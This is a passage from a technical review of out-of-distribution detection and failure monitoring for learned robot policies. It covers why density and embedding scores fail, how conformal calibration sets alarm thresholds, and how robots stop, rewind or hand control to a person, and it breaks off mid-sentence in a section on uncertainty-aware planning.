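Training the CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about noise lowered its average confidence on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 0.80 to 0.26. The training did not help on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of object but resemble those in CIFAR-10 more closely than SVHN's do. Average confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.76.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a network built from functions whose values shrink with distance, such as the Gaussian kernel that Keller and colleagues use, has low confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later gave ReLU classifiers a similar guarantee by adding a class whose logit outgrows all the others as the input is scaled up.

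The result applies directly to a ReLU policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions with a softmax. Far from the data, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, so the entropy of its choices is close to zero.

A network that outputs a steering angle behaves differently. It follows from the third step that, far along the line, ensemble member m outputs bₘα + aₘ. If the slopes bₘ differ, the variance between members grows with the square of α, so doubt rises as it should. But most machines limit their actions. Suppose three members have slopes of 1, 3 and 5 degrees and zero intercepts, and steering is limited to 30 degrees. At α = 2, they output 2, 6 and 10 degrees, with a variance of about 10.7. At α = 40, all three outputs are limited to 30 degrees, so the variance is zero.

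Such large inputs can occur, for example when a sensor reports millimetres instead of metres. Much the same argument applies if only one input grows. A simple check on the range of each input would catch most of these cases. The theorem also doesn't cover VLAs built on transformers, which multiply activations together and so are not piecewise linear. It gives a reason not to trust the confidence of current robot policies by default, but it doesn't predict how they will behave.

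### Density models that rate house numbers above photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density model can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, even though such a model seems safer because training raises the density of the data and the total probability has to be 1. They trained Glow, a normalising flow (an invertible network that turns images into noise), on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN.

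Glow used an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Two other types of density model gave the same ranking, and so did the averaged likelihoods of five separately trained flows. An image of one uniform colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign the photographs a higher likelihood.

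Part of the explanation is that images of house numbers have roughly the same average as the training images but vary less around it. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Leaving out a constant, its average log density is −0.5 on its training data and −0.125 on new data with the same mean and half the standard deviation. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raises their likelihood.

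In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the same group pointed out that typical data need not lie where the density is highest. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but almost all of its samples lie about 55 units away. Their test therefore flags inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases, but not all.

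Neither account explains why a network would put high density on house numbers in particular. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and these relations are much the same in all kinds of pictures. They improved detection by changing the network's structure to make it rely more on the content of the image.

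It also seems odd that a flow never generates the images to which it gives the highest density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability. Suppose a model spreads almost all its probability evenly over a line of length 1, where the density is about 1, and puts the remaining millionth on a separate stretch one billionth long. The density on that stretch is 1,000, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

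Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they fill a much thinner part of the space of possible images. A model can give that part a high density while assigning it almost no total probability. Complex images fill more of the space, so a high density there would add up to substantial total probability, and the model would generate such images. This explains why a model can give high density to unfamiliar images that are simple but not to ones that are complex. Kamkari and colleagues accept an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model's density also extends in many directions around it. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) combines a measure of image complexity with the likelihood of the noise vector, and this method detected all the unfamiliar image sets it was tested on.

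The failure matters for robot monitors such as FAIL-Detect, which use the length of a flow's noise vector instead of the full density, because the length alone can also fail. In the first Glow experiment, the noise vectors of the house numbers were slightly less likely than those of the photographs, and the house numbers' higher density came from the other term, which measures how much the flow stretches space. But Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a flow that stretched space equally for every image, so that only the length affected the ranking, and the house numbers still ranked higher.

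Most monitors apply density models to embeddings, not pixels, which removes some of the dependence on neighbouring pixels but doesn't guarantee a good detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted Gaussian distributions to an image classifier's embeddings, as the Mahalanobis distance does. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with an identity matrix, the distributions fitted the familiar data less well but detected unfamiliar data better.

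### Different inputs with the same embedding

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The training task did not require the network to represent the visible differences between dogs and cats, and their embeddings overlapped almost completely.

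This is usually called feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to networks discarding information that does not help on the training data.

Some training methods encourage the collapse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained together with a Gaussian process that uses the networks' embeddings. The training loss includes the log determinant of the similarity matrix. For two inputs with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which falls from 1 to 0.19 as k rises from 0 to 0.9. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving embeddings closer together.

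Their remedy is to limit how far the network can distort distances. It uses residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input, so that f(x) = x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c, and c is below 1, then for any two inputs

(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

The left side holds because the correction can cancel at most the fraction c of the distance, so two different inputs can't end up in the same place. The right side keeps the network smooth. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by estimating the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scaling the matrix down if the estimate is too high. For example, a matrix that stretches vectors by up to a factor of 4 must be divided by 5 to meet a limit of 0.8.

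van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two such Gaussian-process methods on separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers:

| Method | AUROC without the constraint | AUROC with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

The unconstrained versions classified nearly as accurately as the constrained ones (about 94% compared with 96%), so it was hard to tell from accuracy that one of them detected new inputs no better than chance. But the comparison overstates the effect of the constraint alone, because the constrained networks also had a different architecture.

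The extra running time is small, about 3% in their tests, but the guarantee is weak in practice. The lower limits of successive layers multiply, so with c = 0.9, ten residual layers could shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) adds that most methods allow c to exceed 1 because this works better, which removes the lower limit. Image networks also reduce the resolution between layers, and images that differ only in fine detail can become identical at this step.

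Even if a network preserved distances between inputs perfectly, those distances would be the wrong ones for many purposes. Spectral normalisation uses ordinary distance, and by that measure slightly dimmer light changes a raw image more than a moved cup does. Postels and colleagues tested several of these methods on images with gradually increasing distortions. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but their scores were poorly calibrated to the networks' errors. For some methods, a stronger constraint was only weakly associated with better detection.

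An alternative is to make the network keep more information, for example by training it to reconstruct its input as well as to do its task. Reversible networks cannot lose information before their last stage, but they need much more memory and can be difficult to train.

Applying any of these remedies to an existing VLA would mean retraining it. Keller and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and assume that its embeddings separate unfamiliar observations from familiar ones. This assumption may hold for one kind of change and fail for another. Li and colleagues see a deeper conflict, because designers build networks to ignore changes such as noise or a shifted image. As a policy gets better at coping with such changes, its embeddings may reveal them less.

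### Detecting missing features instead of new ones

Vision researchers found that they could often detect new kinds of objects better by checking whether a classifier's largest logit was low than by computing more elaborate distance scores. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed an explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. A logit is a weighted sum of feature activations, and a new object activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class. The detector therefore responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of anything new.

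They trained a classifier on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Pictures from those six classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and pictures from the other four activated about 6. To check that the missing activations were due to the objects, they trained another classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and boats, and blurred only the object in each test picture. Features that weakened had to be responding to the object and not to its surroundings.

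They then examined 857 pictures of new kinds of object. The picture with the lowest top logit had a value about 7.5 below the usual level for familiar pictures of the predicted class. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of that class accounted for 6.2 of the difference. The same features produced nearly all the variation in score across the 857 pictures.

The hypothesis also led to three predictions:

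| Prediction | Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The largest logit beats the Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis, then largest logit (CIFAR-10) | 0.597, 0.883 |
| Hiding a familiar object makes it look new | Clear, then blurred familiar objects | 0.671, 0.540 |
| Learning more classes improves detection | 10 training classes, then 90 (CIFAR-100) | 0.757, 0.886 |

All three held, but they do not support the hypothesis equally well. The Mahalanobis distance may do badly simply because it includes many features that are irrelevant to the new objects. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular set of new images, the distance's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The third result fits any theory in which richer features help. The blurring experiments are better evidence because they trace the change in score to particular features.

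If the hypothesis is right, something new can go undetected when it appears beside something familiar. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a cup, and a child's hand is resting next to it. The cup still activates all its usual features, and the network may have no feature that responds to hands. Dietterich and Guyer did not test such scenes but expect detection to fail in them. They suggest identifying the objects first and scoring each one separately. The opposite mistake is also likely, since a familiar cup half hidden by the robot's own arm may look new. Anyone who can alter the input could deliberately lower a familiarity score.

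A policy has no logits for objects, so the experiments do not transfer directly to robots. However, an embedding distance depends on learned features in the same way that logits do.

### Ensemble members that learn the same function

An ensemble can avoid these problems only if its members learn different features or use them differently. Dietterich and Guyer expected little benefit from ensembles whose members all use the same familiar features. Training on large amounts of data or using very large networks may make the members more alike.

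*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case in which the loss of disagreement is certain. If many separately trained networks are divided into groups of M, the variance between the groups' average outputs is 1/M of the variance between individual networks. For example, if individual networks' steering angles have a variance of 96 at an unfamiliar obstacle, the averages of groups of 12 have a variance of only 8. As M grows, the disagreement between groups vanishes everywhere, including far from the data.

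Kirsch trained 24 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared groupings that ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less with one another about images of house numbers and detected them slightly less well. By Kirsch's account, this small drop was enough to lose the advantage over much simpler scores.

Kirsch suggests, more speculatively, that a single wide network already works like an ensemble because its layers average the contributions of many units. If so, each member of an ensemble of wide networks would itself be an ensemble, and the members would disagree less than the members of an ensemble of narrow networks. A mathematical theory of infinitely wide networks also suggests that width reduces disagreement, since under certain conditions these networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights.

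To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, at increasing widths. Accuracy hardly changed as the networks got wider, but they disagreed less on both digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROC for telling the two apart still rose slightly, because the scores shrank for both kinds of picture without mixing up their order. Kirsch was reproducing an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection got markedly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. Disagreement may therefore fall without changing the ranking, but an alarm threshold chosen for a small model could be far too high for a larger one.

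Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off parts of its weights. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, which suggests that the wide network's final output had hidden some of their diversity. But the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the original network's entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the results are consistent with this explanation but do not show that it is the cause. The experiments used image models, so they do not show how much disagreement a large VLA would lose.

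More training data can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a classifier with Bayesian methods. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, because it concerns which of the known labels is correct and disappears with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

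A comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues suggests that the argument depends on the type of model. They fitted two approximations of a Gaussian process to points on a curve with a gap in the middle. One, which used a fixed number of random features, was very uncertain in the gap after 1,000 training points but as certain there as anywhere else after a million. The other, which kept the Gaussian process's reliance on distance, stayed uncertain in the gap with either amount of data. Li and colleagues' result applies to a network's last layer because that layer has a fixed number of features. The result does not show that a distance-based score must lose its sensitivity as demonstrations accumulate, as long as the embedding keeps the inputs apart.

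### What familiar data alone can determine

A better algorithm might not avoid all these failures. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied algorithms that see only familiar examples and must then handle every possible kind of unfamiliar input. They proved that no such algorithm can always approach the best possible detector when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

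Detection can be impossible to learn when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, because the best decision depends on data the algorithm never sees. Suppose 10% of a robot's familiar scenes show an empty table, and familiar and unfamiliar scenes are equally common in use. The detector should accept an empty table if 1% of the unfamiliar scenes show one, but raise an alarm if 60% do. The training data are identical in both cases. Fang and colleagues also found cases without overlap where detection cannot be learned. They proved that it can be learned under stronger conditions, for example when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the class of detectors is flexible enough.

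Li and colleagues make a related objection to density scores. The odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a density model supplies only the lower half. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because a harmless −2 looks as odd as a 2. A badly wrong model, with its centre far to the left, ranks values from low to high and reaches about 0.92, the best possible.

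Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, partly defend likelihood as a score. They prove that it is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, because the numerator of the ratio is then constant. But inputs spread evenly over pixel values will usually not be spread evenly over embeddings, so the defence depends on choosing the right space. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a classifier's embeddings to test whether the earlier failures came from using pixels.

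Another defence is that larger models, trained on more varied data, learn more of the relevant differences. Li and colleagues agree that such pre-training generally helps. They also trained a classifier to separate labelled familiar and unfamiliar images using embeddings from a version of DINOv2, a very large vision model trained on images from the internet. The classifier still fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC, a gap they call irreducible. The gap may be reducible, because the classifier could draw only a straight boundary through the embeddings, and a curved one might have separated the images better.

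Earlier studies also reported that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that those studies compared many different architectures and focused on a few simple scores. It re-examines the link across different training methods and a much wider range of scores.

Results outside vision can be far worse. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on networks that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that needed no labelled examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and the best of them averaged 0.531. Classifiers trained with labels for the task averaged 0.543, so in most settings the embeddings seem to contain little information that would separate familiar inputs from new ones.

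Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. They cite driving as a case where the surprises are different each time.

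A score could still be useful for a particular robot, because the impossibility results concern every kind of unfamiliar input and a designer may care about only a dozen. But the designer has to test the score on each kind separately, and a planner that searches for low-scoring actions may still find a kind that nobody tested.

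## Turning a score into an alarm and a response

To use an unfamiliarity score, someone must choose the value that triggers an alarm and decide what the robot should do next. Kelly and colleagues took their threshold from the driver's interventions, which gave them no control over the rate of false alarms. Many recent monitors instead use conformal prediction, which needs only a set of successful rollouts and limits how often the monitor interrupts a policy that would have succeeded.

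### Conformal calibration

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm during a successful rollout.
2. Run the policy until it has succeeded n times, and compute the score at every step of those rollouts.
3. Keep only the maximum score of each rollout, because one high score is enough to raise an alarm.
4. Sort the n maxima from smallest to largest.
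5. Take the maximum at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest maxima are 6.0, 6.4 and 9.7, the threshold is the 18th smallest, 6.4.

The bound on false alarms follows from counting. Suppose the policy succeeds a 20th time under the same conditions. If the 20 rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new rollout's maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, ignoring ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has probability 2/20, or 0.1.

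This argument holds however the scores are distributed, even if they are useless for detecting failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy the same bound but detect only about 10% of failures.

The number of successful rollouts limits how small α can be. Huang, Cai and colleagues calibrated their surgical monitors with 19 successes and α = 0.05, so each threshold was the largest of the 19 maxima. A bound of 1% requires at least 99 successes. The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 19 successes and α = 0.1, the resulting threshold has about an 8% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

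### Missed failures and changed conditions

Conformal calibration does not bound the rate of missed failures. Agia points out that such a bound would require unsuccessful rollouts as well as successful ones. In the surgical tests, monitors calibrated to the same 5% level detected from 1.6% to 95.6% of failures, depending on the score and the camera.

The bound on false alarms also stops holding when conditions change, because new rollouts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. Agia tested this in a simulation where two mobile robots close a box, with thresholds set from 50 successful rollouts under ordinary conditions. Under those conditions, three monitors that compared image embeddings raised false alarms on 2% to 5% of successes. When the box had an unfamiliar size or shape, the policy succeeded 41% of the time, and all three monitors raised an alarm on every success.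 This is a serious limitation because monitors are needed mainly for unfamiliar conditions.

Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions restores the bound for those conditions. But someone first has to notice the change, then let the policy run without a calibrated alarm until there are enough successes for recalibration.

### Thresholds per frame, per rollout and over time

Some designers pool the scores of all frames and set the threshold at a quantile of the pool. α is then a rate per frame, so with α = 0.01, a successful rollout of 300 frames has three frames above the threshold on average. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) used pooled frames from ten successful rollouts. Its detector's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.95 as α was lowered from 0.05 to 0.001. Ten rollouts could not support a bound of 0.001 per rollout, because the lowest bound they allow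 is 1/11, or about 9%.

Using each rollout's maximum avoids this problem, but a single constant threshold has to accommodate the most difficult moment of the task. If the score normally rises whenever the gripper touches something, a threshold high enough for contact may miss a failure while the arm is moving freely. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold vary with time in their detector, FAIL-Detect:

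1. Divide the successful rollouts into two groups.
2. From one group, compute the average score μ(t) at each time step t and a typical deviation from it, s(t).
3. For each rollout in the other group, find the largest value of (score − μ(t))/s(t).
4. Take the conformal quantile h of these values.
5. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds μ(t) + h · s(t).

Suppose h is 3. If the score averages 2 during free movement with a deviation of 0.5, and 8 during contact with a deviation of 1, the thresholds are 3.5 and 11. A score of 6 now raises an alarm during free movement but not during contact. Each rollout still contributes a single number to the quantile, so the bound covers the whole rollout. However, a robot that starts late may reach the contact phase after the threshold has dropped again.

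Römer, Kobras and colleagues also tried a simpler variant in their detector, FIPER, taking a separate quantile of the scores at each time step. That limits false alarms at any one step but not over a whole rollout. They compared all three kinds of threshold on five tasks, giving detection time as a share of the time limit:

| FIPER's threshold | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Mean detection time |
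|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from rollout maxima | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Time-varying band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |

FIPER's main results use the separate quantiles, so the bound does not apply to them. Even the constant threshold and the band raised false alarms on 13% and 16% of successful rollouts, although the researchers had set α between 1% and 10%. This is probably because many test rollouts had unfamiliar objects or starting positions. The researchers also trained one of the scores on the calibration rollouts, which the theory strictly rules out.

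Letting the threshold vary does not always help. In the surgical tests, it lowered the best monitor's detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5% and its false-alarm rate from 2.5% to zero. For action-chunk entropy, the detection rate fell from 29.4% to 10.0% and the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 17.5%.

The timing of an alarm also depends on how the monitor combines scores over time. Agia's STAC score measures how much the policy's planned actions change from one decision to the next, and adds up these changes from the start of the rollout. The sum grows with time, so a failed rollout that runs to the time limit will eventually look abnormal even if each change is small. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, putting a square nut on a rod, successful rollouts took an average of 151 steps, but STAC's alarms came at step 352 on average. Scoring single steps against a time-varying band brought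 the average alarm forward to step 119.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues likewise found that accumulated scores distinguished failures mainly by their length. When they used only the current score, isolated odd observations raised alarms on most successful rollouts. FIPER sums scores over recent decisions as a compromise between the two.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a policy fails in 5% of its rollouts, and the monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. In 1,000 rollouts, the monitor detects 40 of the 50 failures and raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 successes. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, correspond to failures.

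If a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed, a smaller share of its alarms will be real as the policy improves. One of Xu and colleagues' policies, which moved a can into a bin, failed only 2% of the time. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only 14% of the alarms on that policy would be real. Their policy for assembling a hanging frame failed 47% of the time after a simulated bump to the camera, and 88% of the alarms on it would be real.

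Balanced accuracy hides this effect because it gives failures and successes equal weight, however rare failures are. A test set can also hide it by including too large a share of failures. Xu and colleagues' policy failed only twice in 50 rollouts of a towel-folding task, and they put both failures into a test set of 20 rollouts. This is reasonable for measuring detection, but it makes failures 2.5 times as common as in the original 50.

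Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. When the failure rate is 5%, detecting every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 81%. But cutting the false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which will usually miss more failures.

### Results for FAIL-Detect and FIPER

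Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Two of the scores, STAC and PCA-kmeans, came from earlier failure detectors. PCA-kmeans is the distance to the nearest cluster of training embeddings. The researchers also tested the scores under changed conditions, such as a camera raised by 10 centimetres during the rollout, a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour.

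The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are optimistic because nobody would know in advance which score would be best. The length of a flow-matching model's noise vector was the most consistent score, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation, compared with nine for STAC and three for PCA-kmeans. It took about 0.04 seconds per decision, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it draws 256 samples from the policy.

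On the real robot, thresholds set under ordinary conditions often worked badly after conditions changed. Most scores did worse, and some raised an alarm on nearly every successful rollout. Xu and colleagues observe that these successes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Counting them that way is reasonable if smooth movement matters, but it changes what the monitor is supposed to predict.

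FIPER raises an alarm only when an observation is unfamiliar and action entropy is high. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). Its average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's noise-length score, 0.68 for STAC and 0.61 for PCA-kmeans. The researchers chose every method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

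Requiring both signals accounts for much of FIPER's accuracy. Entropy alone reached 0.74 and unfamiliarity alone 0.67. When either signal could raise the alarm at the same per-step quantiles, the monitor detected every failure but also interrupted 95% of the successes. If each signal has a bound on its false-alarm rate, requiring both preserves that bound, because a false alarm then occurs only when both signals are wrong at once. If either signal is enough, the probability of a false alarm can be as high as the sum of the two signals' probabilities.

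Raising an alarm when either signal fires can still be worthwhile if the signals detect different failures and rarely raise false alarms. Agia's Sentinel combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks video of the robot for lack of progress. In 20 rollouts of a real chair-pushing task, STAC detected eight of the ten failures, the vision-language model detected nine, and together they detected all ten with one false alarm.

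### Stopping, falling back and rewinding

The simplest response is to stop. Stopping suits an arm above an empty table but not a car in fast traffic, and a surgical instrument that freezes while holding tissue may do harm. Stopping is also too late if the failure has already happened. On recorded rollouts, the wrist-camera monitor from Huang, Cai and colleagues raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, and 3.4 seconds after it began when a needle had started in an unusual position.

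A fallback controller takes over with a simpler, more predictable behaviour, such as braking in the lane or returning the arm to a fixed pose. It has to work safely from whatever state the robot is in when the alarm comes. Zheng and colleagues object that fixed poses don't take into account how far the task has progressed, so the robot may be safe but no closer to finishing.

Rewind-IL returns the robot to an earlier point in the task and lets the policy try again. Before deployment, a vision-language model selects good restarting points from the demonstration videos, such as the moment just after a grasp. For each point, the system stores the policy's embedding of a typical frame. During a rollout, it records the arm's position whenever the current embedding comes closest to a stored one. After an alarm, the system moves the arm back to the most recent suitable position, discards the old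 plan and continues.

The alarm comes from TIDE, a score that compares overlapping plans, much as VLA-FAIL's consistency check does. On six real two-armed tasks, with a policy that produces one action chunk per observation, TIDE's average balanced accuracy was 0.95. FAIL-Detect reached 0.78, random network distillation 0.75 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.58. The FAIL-Detect baseline used a distillation score rather than the noise-length score that Xu and colleagues found best, so the comparison does not test FAIL-Detect at its strongest. TIDE missed half of the failures in towel folding, where plans vary even when the task goes well.

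Zheng and colleagues then measured how often the robot completed the tasks, with 20 rollouts per task and condition. In the disturbed rollouts, a person moved objects or reopened drawers until part of the task failed.

| Detector and recovery | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| TIDE, return to a stored restarting point | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect, return to a stored restarting point | 74.2% | 67.5% |
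| TIDE, back up until the score falls | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The place the robot returned to mattered far more than the detector. Backing up only until the score fell left the robot on the path that had just led to the failure. FAIL-Detect had a much lower balanced accuracy than TIDE, yet with good restarting points it recovered most of the benefit. One reason may be that a false alarm does little harm here, since the robot only repeats part of the task.

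Rewinding moves the arm but not the objects, so it can't bring back a cup that has rolled off the table. It also works only if the direct return path is clear and the policy can do the task from the restarting point. For the simulated tests, Zheng and colleagues excluded tasks that the policy rarely completed, such as one with a success rate of 6%.

### Asking a person and taking control back

A person can recover from situations that no stored position covers, and their corrections can become new training data. But asking for help requires deciding when the person should take over and when the policy may resume. In HG-DAgger, the driver makes both decisions, while *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates them.

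AutoIntervene stores the embedding of each moment in the training rollouts, along with the actions that followed. At each check, it looks for stored moments with similar camera images and compares their actions with the chunk of actions the policy proposes. The policy passes if the images are similar enough and the actions are close enough. Two failed checks in a row give control to the operator, and two passes in a row return it to the policy.

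While the policy is in control, the system searches only the part of the task that the policy should have reached, for the same reason that VLAConf uses the step number. It searches the whole task while the operator is in control, because the operator may have moved the task forwards or backwards.

Tang and Zhi also use different thresholds for taking control from the policy and for giving it back. They set each limit for taking control so that 5% of the checks on held-out demonstrations fall on the wrong side of it. They use 30% for returning control, which is stricter. Without this gap, control can switch back and forth when a score hovers around a single threshold. The thresholds are quantiles of individual checks, so they don't bound the number of unnecessary requests per rollout.

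Tang and Zhi tested the handovers on a robot opening a box, with ten rollouts in which they moved the box by 5 centimetres and ten in which they did not. AutoIntervene made every handover correctly and never interrupted an undisturbed rollout. RND-DAgger, which applies one novelty threshold in both directions, took control correctly in 80% of the disturbed rollouts but interrupted 90% of the undisturbed ones. Ten successes in ten rollouts are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

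They also trained policies on the corrections from two rounds of deployment, on seven real tasks:

| Training data | Average success | Extra expert time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Corrections, with the operator choosing when | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Corrections, with AutoIntervene choosing when | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage over the operator's own timing to operators keeping control after the problem is solved, which adds examples of things the policy can already do. The operator's timing still gave slightly better results on two of the seven tasks.

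### When to ask for help

The best moment to ask for help depends on the purpose. For safety, an early request is usually better because it leaves the person time to act. For training, a request can come too early as well as too late. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated drawer task in which the robot had to grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. An expert program took over at one of six fixed times, and a policy was trained on the same number of expert actions for each time. The policy's later success rate was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80, because fewer of the recorded actions were then spent on opening the drawer, which the policy could already do.

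TimelyDAgger starts from a threshold on rollout maxima and adjusts it after each request. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the system lowers the threshold. If the expert undoes nothing and the policy would have acted the same way, the request came too early, and the system raises it. Each adjustment multiplies the threshold by exp(−β) or exp(β). With β = 0.1, a threshold of 10 becomes about 9.0 or 11.1. The adjusted threshold no longer has the conformal bound because it depends on the expert's reactions.

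The score measures the part of a VLA's internal features that the main directions of variation in the training data cannot reproduce. Across 11 simulated tasks with π0.5, the policy's average success rate after training was 70% with TimelyDAgger, 52% with Diff-DAgger, and 46% with either full demonstrations or a stand-in for human timing. The stand-in was designed to take over only after a predefined sign of failure, so an attentive person might have done better. TimelyDAgger also came first on a real cable-insertion task, but those results come from selected runs of 30 trials.

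Conformal calibration can also control the number of requests. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) measure a state's novelty by its distance to the k-th nearest state the expert has labelled. Their threshold is a quantile of this distance over states the learner itself has visited, including those on the way to failure, so α sets roughly what share of states need a label. The expert can supply the labels after the rollout. ThriftyDAgger also works from a budget for requests. Zhao and colleagues tested this novelty score as a failure detector on their 11 tasks. The area under its precision–recall curve averaged 0.94, compared with 0.97 for their own score and 0.85 for Diff-DAgger's. They did not compare the policies that would result from using each score to request labels.

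All these methods require access to the expert while the designer tunes the system. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025) removes that access in YRC-Bench, a benchmark that compares rules for yielding control to an expert. The agent trains without the expert and must then decide when to yield in environments that differ from those in training. A rule like TimelyDAgger's would have to start there with an unadjusted threshold, because its only information about timing comes from the expert's corrections.

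## Avoiding unfamiliar states in planning and reinforcement learning

An alarm interrupts a policy that has already chosen its action. A planner that compares several actions can penalize each one for unfamiliarity, as well as for the time the task takes, before it chooses. The robot then tends to stay where training data are plentiful, and the alarm may never be needed.

### Slowing down and keeping away

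A robot that learns to avoid collisions by trial and error has to crash sometimes. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted those crashes to happen at low speed. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of actions and outputs a number f. A logistic function L turns f into a probability between 0 and 1. An ensemble with dropout supplies a mean and a standard deviation for f, and the planner uses

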